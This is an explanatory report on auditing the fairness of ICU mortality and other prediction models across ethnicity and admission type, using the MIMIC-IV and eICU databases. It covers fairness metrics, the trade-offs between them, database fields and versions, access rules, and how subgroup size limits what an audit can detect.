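# Using the MIMIC-IV and eICU critical-care databases to audit fairness across ethnicity and admission type

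## What a fairness audit in intensive care measures

A fairness audit tests whether a model's performance differs between groups of patients. In intensive care, the model usually estimates a patient's risk of dying, and the groups come from the hospital record. An audit might compare patients of different ethnicities, or patients admitted as emergencies with those admitted for a planned operation. Much of this work uses two public collections of US records. MIMIC-IV (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) holds records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and the eICU Collaborative Research Database (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) covers stays at 208 hospitals.

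### Intensive care, its records and its models

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. It has machines, such as ventilators, that do part of an organ's work, and enough staff to watch each patient closely. *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan et al., 2017) reports ICU death rates of 10% to 29%, depending on age and illness, the highest of any hospital unit.

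Close monitoring in intensive care produces a lot of data, and the hospital keeps some of it in an electronic health record. The record holds vital signs, laboratory results, drug orders, procedures, diagnosis codes for billing and clinicians' notes, along with administrative details such as age, insurance and ethnicity. Staff enter all this for treatment and billing rather than research, and Johnson and colleagues warn that the data are often sporadic and noisy as a result.

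A mortality model uses measurements from the first hours of an ICU stay to estimate the probability that the patient will die before leaving hospital. Harutyunyan and colleagues used 17 physiological variables from the first 48 hours of stays in MIMIC-III, the forerunner of MIMIC-IV. Of the 21,139 stays in their mortality task, 13.23% ended in death. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) applies the same 48-hour convention to MIMIC-IV, where 13.4% of the selected patients died. Clinicians want such predictions so that they can spot patients at risk early, and hospitals also use them to compare themselves with one another. For these comparisons, hospitals can adjust for how ill their patients were with APACHE IV, a fixed formula that estimates the risk of death from the first 24 hours of data.

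A length-of-stay model estimates how many more days a patient will stay, which helps a hospital plan beds and staff. A readmission model estimates the chance that a patient who goes home will have to return, which helps the hospital decide who needs more follow-up.

To act on a probability, someone has to choose a cut-off above which the model flags a patient. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that this choice is medical rather than statistical. They point out that a cut-off of 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each correctly flagged patient.

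### Four measures on one hundred patients

Suppose an ICU has 100 patients, 50 in group A and 50 in group B. A mortality model gives every patient a risk of either 10% or 60%, and the unit counts a 60% risk as a flag. (The death rates here are higher than in most real units, to keep the numbers whole.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 60% (flagged) | 10 patients, 6 die | 30 patients, 18 die |
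| Risk of 10% (not flagged) | 40 patients, 4 die | 20 patients, 2 die |
| All patients | 50 patients, 10 die | 50 patients, 20 die |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event, here death, whom the model flags. It is 6 of 10 in group A and 18 of 20 in group B. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the event whom the model flags. It is 4 of 40 survivors in group A and 12 of 30 in group B.

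Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and the observed frequency of the event. Here it is exact in both groups, since 60% of patients with a predicted risk of 60% die, and 10% of those with a predicted risk of 10% die. Some audits check only a weaker version, calibration-in-the-large, which compares the average predicted risk in a group with its overall death rate.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who had the event above a random patient who did not. Pairing each of the 10 patients in group A who died with each of the 40 survivors gives 400 pairs. The patient who died has the higher predicted risk in 216 of them. The risks are equal in another 168, and each of those counts as half. The total is 300 out of 400, or an AUROC of 0.75. The same calculation for group B gives 450 out of 600, also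 0.75. A model that ranked patients at random would score 0.5.

The model serves the two groups equally well by AUROC and calibration. Its sensitivity is worse for group A, where it fails to flag four of the ten patients who die. Its false-positive rate is worse for group B, where it flags 12 patients who survive. Which group is served worse overall depends on what a flag leads to. If a flag brings a senior doctor to the bedside, a missed death is the worse error, so the model serves group A worse. If it starts a conversation about withdrawing treatment, a false alarm may be far worse, which would make group B the worse served.

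A model can also have a good AUROC and poor calibration, because AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Halving every predicted risk in group B, to 5% and 30%, leaves its AUROC at 0.75, but the model then predicts 10 deaths in a group where 20 occur, and a cut-off at 50% flags nobody in it. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women it had an AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than it had predicted.

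An ICU mortality model can also look fair on one metric and unfair on another. In *Peeking into a black box*, Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022) retrained the mortality model of Harutyunyan and colleagues on patients from Stanford. Black patients then had the best calibration-in-the-large (average calibration) of any ethnic group but by far the worst discrimination, which is the model's ability to rank patients by risk, measured by AUROC. The test set was small and the confidence intervals wide, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but an auditor who checked only average calibration would have reported that the model suited Black patients best. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), a study of ways to make MIMIC-IV mortality models fairer, found that the same remedy could look quite different under AUROC, sensitivity and the false-positive rate.

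Even small gaps between groups need to be explained in practical terms. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) reports racial gaps of 0.011 in AUROC and 0.034 in the false-negative rate, the share of readmissions that the model misses. The second gap means that the model misses 34 more patients in one racial group than in another for every 1,000 who return to hospital. The AUROC gap is hard to express in terms that ward staff would recognise.

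van de Sande, van Bommel and colleagues (2022), who called for routine audits of ICU models in *Algorithmic fairness audits in intensive care medicine*, suggest starting with discrimination and calibration in each subgroup and adding other measures as the clinical problem requires. They doubt that any one metric fits every case. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls the selection of a metric a policy choice. Researchers have names for the usual options: "equal opportunity" asks for the same sensitivity in every group, and "equalised odds" asks for the same sensitivity and the same false-positive rate.

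### Why the measures conflict

A model usually cannot pass every fairness measure at once. Two results show why, both prompted by a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high risk. The company behind the score replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups.

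Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the company's finding made ProPublica's unavoidable. Let *p* be the share of a group that has the event, and let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged patients who have it. Then

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{sensitivity}$$

In the invented ICU, the PPV is 60% in both groups, while the death rate *p* is 20% in group A and 40% in group B. Suppose somebody improves the model for group A, raising its sensitivity to 90%, the same as group B's, while keeping the PPV at 60%. By the formula, group A's false-positive rate is then 15%, compared with 40% for group B. As long as the death rates differ and the PPV is the same in both groups, the groups must differ in sensitivity or the false-positive rate, or both.

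Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for predicted risks without a cut-off. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average risk across the two groups among people who have the event, and equal average risk across the two groups among people who do not. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same event rate.

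The invented patients show why. Calibration requires the predicted risks in each group to add up to its number of deaths, 10 in group A and 20 in group B. Suppose that patients who die have the same average risk *x* in both groups, and that survivors have the same average risk *y*. Then 10*x* + 40*y* = 10 and 20*x* + 30*y* = 20. The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means the model is certain about every patient and always right. The model in the example instead gives patients who die an average risk of 40% in group A and 55% in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or event rates are nearly equal.

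Neither exception applies to ICU data. Among the MIMIC-III patients that Röösli and colleagues examined, the share of stays that ended in death was 8.1% for Hispanic patients, 9.2% for Black patients, 12.9% for white patients and 13.8% for Asian patients.

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, pointed out that calibration and equal error rates conflict when a single output has to meet both conditions. They asked instead for a calibrated score and for equal error rates in the yes-or-no decisions that follow from one shared cut-off. Such a score sometimes exists, and they built one for COMPAS, but it requires sufficiently informative data. The predictive value of a flag then differs between groups, and the decisions are in general no longer the most accurate ones available. Whether that is a good trade in a hospital is debatable, since it means blurring information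 that a doctor might have used.

### A performance gap is not a care gap

Unequal error rates are not by themselves evidence of a fault in the model. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible predictor, given unlimited and representative data, will generally perform differently between groups if the groups themselves differ.

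The invented ICU is an example of this. A patient with a 60% risk is equally likely to die in either group, but group B has 30 such patients to group A's 10, which accounts for the whole difference in sensitivity and false-positive rate. Pfohl and colleagues propose checking for this by reweighting the whole population to match the subgroup's mix of patients, then comparing the two. If the whole unit had group B's mix of risks, its sensitivity would be 90% and its false-positive rate 40%, the same as group B's. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a bad model can also pass this check, so an auditor still has to test whether the model fits each group well.

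A gap explained this way can still reflect unfairness. Group B may have more high-risk patients because they reach the ICU later, or because they had worse care for years beforehand. That would be a care gap, a difference in the treatment patients receive or in the outcomes that result. An audit directly measures only performance gaps, which are differences in how well a model predicts. Either kind of gap can occur without the other. If a hospital neglects one group and more of its patients die, a model can learn to predict those deaths accurately, and the audit will show excellent performance for that group.

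The best-known example comes from outside intensive care. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* describes a hospital algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for their need. Black patients had had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Correcting it would have raised their share of the extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. An audit of how well the algorithm predicted cost could have missed this bias, because it came from the choice to predict cost instead of need.

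Good performance also does not show that a model helps anyone. Van Calster and colleagues say that discrimination and calibration cannot by themselves justify using a model in practice, and Pfohl and colleagues judge fairness by how using a model affects outcomes. To measure that effect, researchers would have to study care with the model in use, because old records do not capture it.

### Why auditors use public databases

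Nearly all of this work nonetheless starts with old patient records, which are confidential. Before public databases existed, a team usually worked on its own hospital's data, and nobody else could check the result. Harutyunyan and colleagues complained that differences in data and task definitions made progress in clinical machine learning hard to measure. They released code that rebuilds their patient selection from MIMIC-III and set aside a fixed test set of 5,070 patients, so that later teams could test their models on the same people. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) used that test set eight years later.

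MIMIC-IV and eICU have similar access terms. A researcher who completes a course on research with human subjects and signs a data use agreement can rerun another researcher's audit on the same patients. The databases are also popular for audits by ethnicity because there are few alternatives. Van de Sande and colleagues note that most ICUs outside the United States do not have ethnicity data available.

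Results can be hard to compare even when studies use the same database. *FoMoH* (2025), an evaluation of models trained on health records, found that definitions of outcomes and of eligible patients vary widely between publications. The AUROCs that two papers report for Black patients in MIMIC-IV may therefore be based on different groups of patients, and even on different definitions of the outcome.

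## What the two databases record

Some of these differences between studies come from the databases. MIMIC-IV covers 15 years of admissions, while eICU covers two. The teams that built them also de-identified patients differently and kept different details about how each patient came to be admitted.

### MIMIC-IV

To build the current version of *MIMIC-IV*, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) listed every patient who entered the emergency department or an ICU at Beth Israel Deaconess between 2008 and 2022, then extracted all the rows about those patients from two of the hospital's databases. They left out people who were under 18 at their first visit. They did not clean the data, because they wanted it to reflect real hospital records, and they warn that some values are implausible.

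MIMIC-IV covers much more than intensive care because the team selected patients rather than visits. It includes 364,627 people, of whom 141,175 came only to the emergency department. The other 223,452 had 546,028 hospitalisations. Only 65,366 people spent time in an ICU, with 94,458 ICU stays in total, and an audit of an ICU model can use only those stays.

The MIMIC-IV tables are grouped into two modules. The hosp module comes from the hospital-wide electronic record and holds laboratory results, prescriptions, diagnoses and billing codes. The icu module comes from MetaVision, the bedside software used in the ICU, and holds what staff charted, including vital signs, fluids and procedures. Ethnicity and admission type are in the hosp module, in a table called *admissions* that has one row for each hospitalisation. An auditor therefore has to match each ICU stay to its hospitalisation to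 get the ethnicity, admission type and outcome.

One hospitalisation can include several ICU stays. Johnson and colleagues merged back-to-back transfers between ICU beds into a single stay, but a patient who moves to an ordinary ward and later returns to the ICU has two stays. Some of these returns are expected after a planned procedure, and others happen because the patient unexpectedly got worse. The team found no reliable way to tell them apart, so it left the problem to researchers.

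The number of deaths in an audit depends on how the auditor handles repeated ICU stays. If a patient has three ICU stays in one hospitalisation and then dies, labelling every stay with the hospital outcome counts three deaths, while keeping only the first stay counts one. The MIMIC documentation describes another possible source of duplicates. When a patient who has died becomes an organ donor, the hospital sometimes opens a new account, which appears in the data as a separate, very short hospitalisation with the same time of death.

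#### Dates and year groups

To protect patients' privacy, the MIMIC-IV team moved all dates to between 2100 and 2200. It shifted all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, so the time between two of that patient's blood tests is still correct. The shift differs between patients, so two people with admissions in "2130" may have been in hospital ten years apart.

Researchers can estimate real dates in MIMIC-IV because it gives one invented year for each patient and the three-year period in which that year really fell. There are five periods, from 2008–2010 to 2020–2022. In the MIMIC documentation's example, a patient's invented year 2153 was really 2008, 2009 or 2010, so an admission in 2154 took place between 2009 and 2011.

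An auditor can use these periods to check only roughly whether a model has become less accurate for one group over the years. If the patient in the example came back in 2164, the real year would be between 2019 and 2021, and the auditor could not tell whether the admission came before or during the COVID-19 pandemic. The team also gave everyone over 89 the same age, 91.

#### Versions

The number of patients in MIMIC-IV depends on the version.

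| Version | Released | Patients | Hospitalisations | ICU stays | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | June 2022 | 315,460 | 454,324 | 76,943 | Deaths after discharge added, newborns removed |
| 2.1 | November 2022 | 299,712 | 431,231 | 73,181 | Some patients withheld |
| 2.2 | January 2023 | 299,712 | 431,231 | 73,181 | Different patients withheld |
| 3.0 | July 2024 | 364,627 | 546,028 | 94,458 | Admissions from 2020 to 2022 added |
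| 3.1 | October 2024 | 364,627 | 546,028 | 94,458 | Errors fixed |

In version 2.1 of MIMIC-IV, the team withheld 15,748 patients, about 5% of the total, as an internal test set. All of them had been in the public version 2.0, so outside researchers may already have trained models on them. Version 2.2 has the same totals as version 2.1, but the team withheld a different set of patients, so two studies can report identical counts without using the same patients.

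In version 3.0, the team also unintentionally changed the codes for some laboratory tests, so an auditor who ran older scripts on that version could have missed those tests or picked up the wrong ones. Version 3.1 restored the old codes. It was still the latest version in November 2026, according to PhysioNet (2026), the website that distributes both databases.

MIMIC-III overlaps with MIMIC-IV for 2008 to 2012. The team gave every patient a new identifier in MIMIC-IV, so researchers cannot tell which patients appear in both. If a model is trained on MIMIC-III and tested on MIMIC-IV, some of the same patients may therefore be in both sets, which would make the model look better than it is. Researchers can avoid this by training on a subset of MIMIC-III, published separately by the team, that contains only patients who are not in MIMIC-IV.

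### eICU

The eICU data come from a remote-monitoring service run by Philips Healthcare, which sells ICU equipment. Clinicians at a distant centre watch ICU patients continuously, alert the bedside staff if a patient suddenly gets worse, and help to plan care. Philips archives the data, and Pollard and colleagues turned part of the archive into a public database. Beth Israel Deaconess, the source of the MIMIC-IV data, does not take part in the programme, so researchers can train a model on one database and test it on the other without the patient overlap that exists between MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV.

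The eICU team released a sample of its archive. It first picked one ICU stay per patient from all hospital discharges in 2014 and 2015. It then drew a random sample of these stays, stratified by hospital, which means each hospital's share of the sample was meant to match its share of the archive. For each patient in the sample, the team added all later stays, even those at other hospitals. Finally, it removed patients who had stayed only in step-down or other low-acuity units, which care for people less ill than ICU patients. The result is 200,859 unit stays by 139,367 patients, in 335 units at 208 hospitals.

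This method preserves the balance between hospitals in the archive, but the archive covers only hospitals that use the Philips service. The sample is not designed to represent American ICU patients, or to include enough patients from each ethnic group for an audit. The 23 hospitals known to have 500 or more beds supply 37% of the stays, while the 46 known to have fewer than 100 beds supply 6%, so a result for the whole database is weak evidence about small hospitals. Only 13 hospitals are known to be in the Northeast, the region that includes Boston.

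#### Missing hospital details

The eICU data include hospitals' region, number of beds and teaching status, so an auditor could check whether a model works worse for Black patients in small hospitals or in the South. However, these details come from a survey with gaps. The region is unknown for 26 hospitals, which account for 7% of stays, and the number of beds is unknown for 42 hospitals, which account for 13% of stays.

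eICU's *hospital* table records the actual region and teaching status. The *apachePredVar* table, which holds the inputs to the APACHE formulas, also has columns for both, but they contain the same default value for every stay.

#### Missing APACHE predictions

The eICU data include the risk of death that APACHE IV predicted for each patient, so researchers can audit the score without recalculating it. These predictions are missing for 64,623 stays, almost a third of the total. APACHE IV does not cover patients with burns, some transplant patients, patients who return to the ICU during the same hospitalisation, or stays shorter than four hours. Predictions are also missing if staff did not record a diagnosis within the first day.

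The last of these reasons depends on paperwork as well as illness, and its quality varies between hospitals. About 9% of hospitals have no APACHE results at all. An audit of APACHE IV on eICU therefore covers at most 136,236 stays and may represent some hospitals' patients much better than others'.

Other kinds of data are missing for technical reasons. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2019) explain in *eICU Collaborative Research Database* that each type of data reached the archive through its own software link, and not every unit had every link. A blank can therefore mean that staff took a measurement but the archive never received it. Only 152 of the 208 hospitals have any data on continuous drug infusions, and almost 90% have no microbiology results, which staff had to enter by hand.

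### The fields an audit needs

The table below sets out the main fields in the two databases.

| | MIMIC-IV 3.1 | eICU 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One Boston hospital, 2008–2022 | 208 US hospitals, 2014–2015 |
| Stays | 94,458 ICU stays | 200,859 unit stays |
| Patients with those stays | 65,366 | 139,367 |
| Ethnicity | `race`, entered at each hospitalisation | `ethnicity`, six options or blank |
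| Urgency of admission | `admission_type`, nine values | No equivalent field; `electiveSurgery`, yes or no |
| Where the patient came from | `admission_location` | `hospitalAdmitSource` and `unitAdmitSource` |
| Type of unit | Worked out from transfers between units | `unitType` |
| Type of stay | Worked out from the order of stays | `unitStayType`, such as admission, readmission or transfer |
| Real date | Three-year period | Year of discharge |
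| Death in hospital | `hospital_expire_flag` | `hospitalDischargeStatus` |
| Death after discharge | `dod`, up to one year | None |

#### Ethnicity

Hospital staff fill in the `race` column in MIMIC-IV at each hospitalisation, so the same patient can have different entries. An auditor has to decide whether to use the entry from each hospitalisation or one value per patient. The MIMIC documentation uses "race" and "ethnicity" for the same column.

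In eICU, staff choose a patient's ethnicity from six options or leave the field blank. The options are Asian, Caucasian, African American, Native American, Hispanic, and Other/Unknown. Because Hispanic is on the same list as Caucasian and African American, the database cannot record that a patient is both Black and Hispanic. Other/Unknown combines patients who do not fit the list with patients whose ethnicity nobody recorded, and an audit cannot separate them.

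#### Admission type

MIMIC-IV has nine admission types:

- EW EMER.
- DIRECT EMER.
- URGENT
- ELECTIVE
- SURGICAL SAME DAY ADMISSION
- OBSERVATION ADMIT
- EU OBSERVATION
- DIRECT OBSERVATION
- AMBULATORY OBSERVATION

EW and EU probably stand for "emergency ward" and "emergency unit", but the documentation does not define them. Four of the nine types involve observation, which in American hospitals usually means a short stay while doctors decide whether to admit the patient formally. These four do not clearly belong to any of the usual categories of emergency, urgent and elective, so each research team must decide how to classify them.

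The admission type describes how the patient came into hospital, which may differ from how they came into the ICU. Someone who arrives for a planned hip replacement and goes into septic shock three days later is still an elective admission, so an audit that compares elective with emergency admissions will count this emergency ICU stay as elective.

eICU has no equivalent field. eICU's *patient* table has only the places from which the patient entered the hospital and the unit, such as the emergency room, the recovery room or another ward, along with the type of unit and the type of stay. Arrival from the emergency room is a reasonable sign of an emergency. Arrival from an ordinary ward is harder to interpret, because the patient may originally have come to hospital for any reason.

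In the APACHE tables, the `electiveSurgery` column is 1 for patients who had elective surgery and 0 for those who had either emergency surgery or no surgery. The underlying entries can separate these last two groups. PhysioNet's *eICU Collaborative Research Database Demo 2.0*, a small sample of the data, shows that staff first recorded whether the patient had come from the operating room or gone there within four hours of admission. An answer about elective surgery appears almost only for patients with a yes to that question.

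An auditor can use the two answers to divide eICU patients into elective surgical, emergency surgical and medical groups. These groups still differ from MIMIC-IV's admission types, because a patient admitted for planned medical treatment cannot be recorded as elective in eICU. If an audit finds a gap between elective and emergency patients in only one database, the different definitions could explain it.

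#### Deaths

Both databases record whether a patient died in hospital. In eICU, 18,004 stays (9.0%) were part of hospitalisations that ended in death, but the patient died in the unit itself in 10,907 (5.4%). Counting hospital deaths instead of unit deaths therefore gives a researcher 65% more events. The hospital outcome is unknown for 1,751 stays.

Only MIMIC-IV records deaths after discharge. The MIMIC-IV team matched patients to Massachusetts death records by name, date of birth and social security number, and removed deaths that occurred more than a year after the patient's last discharge. A missing date of death should mean that the patient lived for at least a year after that discharge, but the patient may instead have died in another state, or the matching may have failed.

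Researchers can use the dates of death in MIMIC-IV to study deaths within, say, 90 days of an ICU admission. eICU doesn't record deaths after discharge, so a patient who went home on day 10 and died on day 12 counts as a survivor. Death in hospital is therefore the outcome to use in an audit that compares the two databases.

MIMIC-IV has included deaths after discharge only since version 2.0, which raised the number of ICU patients with a date of death from 8,223 to 23,844. A study that counted every recorded death in version 1.0 in effect counted only deaths in hospital, so its results are not comparable with those of a study that used the same column in version 2.0 or later.

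#### The order of stays

Many researchers keep only each patient's first ICU stay to avoid counting anyone twice. This is simple in MIMIC-IV because the shifted dates preserve the order of events, although a patient's first recorded stay may not be their first ever. It is harder in eICU, which gives times in minutes from the start of each unit stay and includes only the year of discharge as a calendar date. Researchers can order the stays within one hospitalisation, but if a patient was hospitalised twice in the same year, they have no systematic way to tell which hospitalisation came first, so two careful teams could choose different "first" stays for the same patient.

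### Access and repeating an audit

PhysioNet distributes both databases free, but only to approved users. Applicants take the required course, sign a data use agreement, and give information about themselves and their research, which PhysioNet's staff check. Students and postdoctoral researchers must name their supervisor as a reference, according to the MIMIC instructions. PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?* gives the usual wait as one to two weeks, but in June 2026 PhysioNet warned applicants to expect significant delays because of staffing changes.

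Under the PhysioNet agreement, users may not share their access, even with colleagues on the same team, so an auditor cannot publish the test patients' records alongside a paper. Users who publish results must also contribute their code to a repository open to other researchers. Another researcher can repeat the audit with that code alone only if it includes every step, from choosing the patients to randomly splitting them into training and test sets, and only if both use the same version of the database.

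Users also promise not to try to identify any patient or institution. If an audit of eICU finds that a model works badly for Black patients at one hospital, the auditor knows the hospital only by a number, so they cannot ask its staff what might explain the result.

PhysioNet does not let anyone change a dataset after publication, so corrections go into a new version, and readers can use the version number in a paper to find the right data. The version number is less reliable for researchers who use Google BigQuery, a cloud service on which they can query MIMIC-IV without downloading it. Its general MIMIC-IV datasets held version 2.2 until late 2024, and Johnson and colleagues announced that they would replace the contents with version 3.1 on 25 November. The same query would then return different patients. BigQuery also has datasets with the version in their names, which avoid the problem.

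Audits of commercial language models face an extra restriction. In September 2025 PhysioNet said the agreement prohibits sending the data to outside companies through their online services, and advised researchers to run models on their own computers. PhysioNet said it could not verify companies' practices, so researchers who do use an online service are responsible for making sure the company does not keep the data.

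Location can also prevent a researcher from repeating an audit. PhysioNet's *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025) says the site now blocks certain datasets for users who are in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or have affiliations there, to comply with a US Department of Justice rule. PhysioNet did not name the datasets. If they include MIMIC-IV or eICU, a team in China that published an audit before July 2025 may no longer be able to rerun its code.

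## How group size limits what an audit can detect

Most patients in both databases are white, and most ICU patients survive. An audit that compares ethnic groups can therefore have only a few hundred deaths, or a few dozen, in the smaller group, so it can easily miss a real gap. An audit's power is the probability that it detects a gap of a given size when the gap exists. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that an audit would detect with a stated power, usually 80%.

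### Patients and deaths in each group

Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful counts for MIMIC-IV in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*. They used version 3.1 to test a severity score, keeping each patient's first ICU stay and dropping stays that were shorter than six hours or had implausible measurements. They counted only deaths in the ICU or within six hours after the patient left it.

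| Ethnicity | Patients | ICU deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 42,338 | 2,544 | 6.0% |
| Black | 5,833 | 349 | 6.0% |
| Hispanic | 2,285 | 124 | 5.4% |
| Asian | 1,925 | 133 | 6.9% |
| Other | 2,471 | 153 | 6.2% |
| Unknown | 9,163 | 1,293 | 14.1% |
| All | 64,015 | 4,596 | 7.2% |

The Unknown group, patients with no recorded ethnicity, has more deaths than the Black, Hispanic, Asian and Other groups combined. An audit can therefore measure a model's performance more precisely for this group than for any other except white patients.

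Dividing patients by admission type as well as ethnicity makes the groups much smaller. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) merged MIMIC-IV's nine admission types into three so that each would have enough patients. The study included 25,879 patients.

| Admission type | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 15,306 | 2,155 | 741 | 502 | 2,965 | 21,669 |
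| Elective | 2,687 | 155 | 75 | 69 | 478 | 3,464 |
| Urgent | 383 | 17 | 16 | 12 | 318 | 746 |

If 10% of the patients in every cell died, an auditor would have about 215 deaths among Black emergency patients, 15 among Black elective patients, and one or two among Black urgent patients. That rate is slightly below the hospital death rates of 11% to 13% in the MIMIC-IV studies mentioned earlier. The elective count is probably too high, because surgeons usually plan operations for people well enough to have them.

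Admission type also varies with ethnicity. In this cohort, 93% of Black patients were emergency admissions, compared with 83% of white patients, so comparing the two groups partly means comparing emergency with planned admissions.

For eICU, Pollard and colleagues count unit stays by ethnicity. The deaths in the table below are estimates that assume a hospital death rate of 8.5%, because *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*, an analysis of 122,919 eICU admissions, found rates of 8% to 9% in the four groups it examined.

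| Ethnicity in eICU | Unit stays | Estimated hospital deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 155,285 | 13,200 |
| African American | 21,308 | 1,800 |
| Hispanic | 7,464 | 630 |
| Asian | 3,270 | 280 |
| Native American | 1,700 | not estimated |
| Other/Unknown | 11,832 | not estimated |

These are stays rather than patients, so the number of different people in each group is smaller than the table suggests.

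### Why deaths matter more than patients

In the cohort of Ellen and colleagues, 349 Black patients died and 5,484 survived. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives 1.9 million pairs for calculating the AUROC, but these pairs are not independent. Each patient who died appears in 5,484 of them, so if the model gives one of these patients an unusually low risk, thousands of pairs are ranked wrongly at once.

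Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, published in 1982, provided a standard way to allow for this. Their formula gives the standard error of an AUROC, which is the typical size of the error that comes from having one random sample of patients instead of another. Let *A* be the AUROC, *d* the number of deaths and *s* the number of survivors. Then

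$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (d-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (s-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{d \times s}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A} \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

*Q*₁ estimates the probability that the model ranks two random patients who died above the same survivor. *Q*₂ estimates the probability that it ranks one random patient who died above two survivors.

The overall AUROC for SOFA-2 in this cohort is 0.77, which gives *Q*₁ = 0.626, *Q*₂ = 0.670 and *A*² = 0.593. For Black patients the numerator is 0.2 + 11.5 + 422.4 = 434.1. Dividing by the 1,913,916 pairs and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0151.

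When there are more than a few deaths, the formula is close to a simpler one:

$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{0.077}{\text{deaths}} + \frac{0.033}{\text{survivors}}$$

For Black patients, deaths contribute 97% of the variance of the AUROC estimate. Doubling the number of survivors would lower the standard error only from 0.0151 to 0.0150, while doubling the number of deaths would lower it to 0.0108. The cohort has 360 fewer Asian patients than Hispanic patients, but nine more of the Asian patients died, so the AUROC is slightly more precise for Asian patients.

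To find the minimum detectable difference, an auditor combines the standard errors of the two groups:

$$\text{gap} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2}$$

The multiplier 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, which corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap, and 0.84, which corresponds to 80% power. White patients have a standard error of 0.0056. The smallest detectable gap relative to white patients is 0.045 for Black patients (2.80 × 0.0161), 0.072 for Hispanic patients and 0.070 for Asian patients. These three thresholds are this report's own calculations from the published counts.

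These thresholds may be slightly too high. Ellen and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the same patients and recalculating the AUROC each time, and their intervals were a little narrower than the formula implies. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) uses a formula by Newcombe to plan validation studies, and that formula gives thresholds of about 0.04 for Black patients and 0.06 for the other two groups.

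Ellen and colleagues treat an AUROC gap above 0.05 as potentially important to patients. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, an audit of the whole cohort would detect a true gap of 0.05 about 88% of the time for Black patients, but only about half the time for Hispanic or Asian patients. Even with an unlimited number of white patients, the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect for Black patients would fall only from 0.045 to 0.042.

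*The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of patients with severe lung failure, planned for 193 patients, 41 of them with the outcome, and an expected AUROC of 0.75. The 95% interval would run from 0.66 to 0.84. That is narrow enough to show that a blood test does better than chance but too wide for a fairness audit, because the AUROCs of two ethnic groups could differ by 0.15 and both fall inside it.

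### Sensitivity and the two-proportion formula

Sensitivity depends only on patients who died, so survivors do not help at all. To compare two groups of equal size, an auditor needs this many deaths in each:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true sensitivities. Detecting a difference between 0.80 and 0.70 takes 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290, deaths per group. At an ICU death rate of 6%, that requires about 4,800 patients per group. Detecting a difference between 0.80 and 0.75 takes nearly four times as many deaths, about 1,090 per group.

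When one group is much larger than the other, an audit needs fewer deaths in the smaller group than it would if the groups were equal in size, about 165 if the smaller group's sensitivity is 0.70. The MIMIC-IV cohort has enough deaths among Black patients, but not among Hispanic or Asian patients.

The false-positive rate is calculated from survivors, who far outnumber the patients who die. If the model wrongly flags 20% of surviving white patients, an audit of the whole cohort could detect a difference between Hispanic and white patients as small as about 2.5 percentage points. The smallest detectable difference in sensitivity is 12 points. An audit may therefore find a statistically significant gap in false alarms but not in missed deaths, even when the gap in missed deaths is several times larger.

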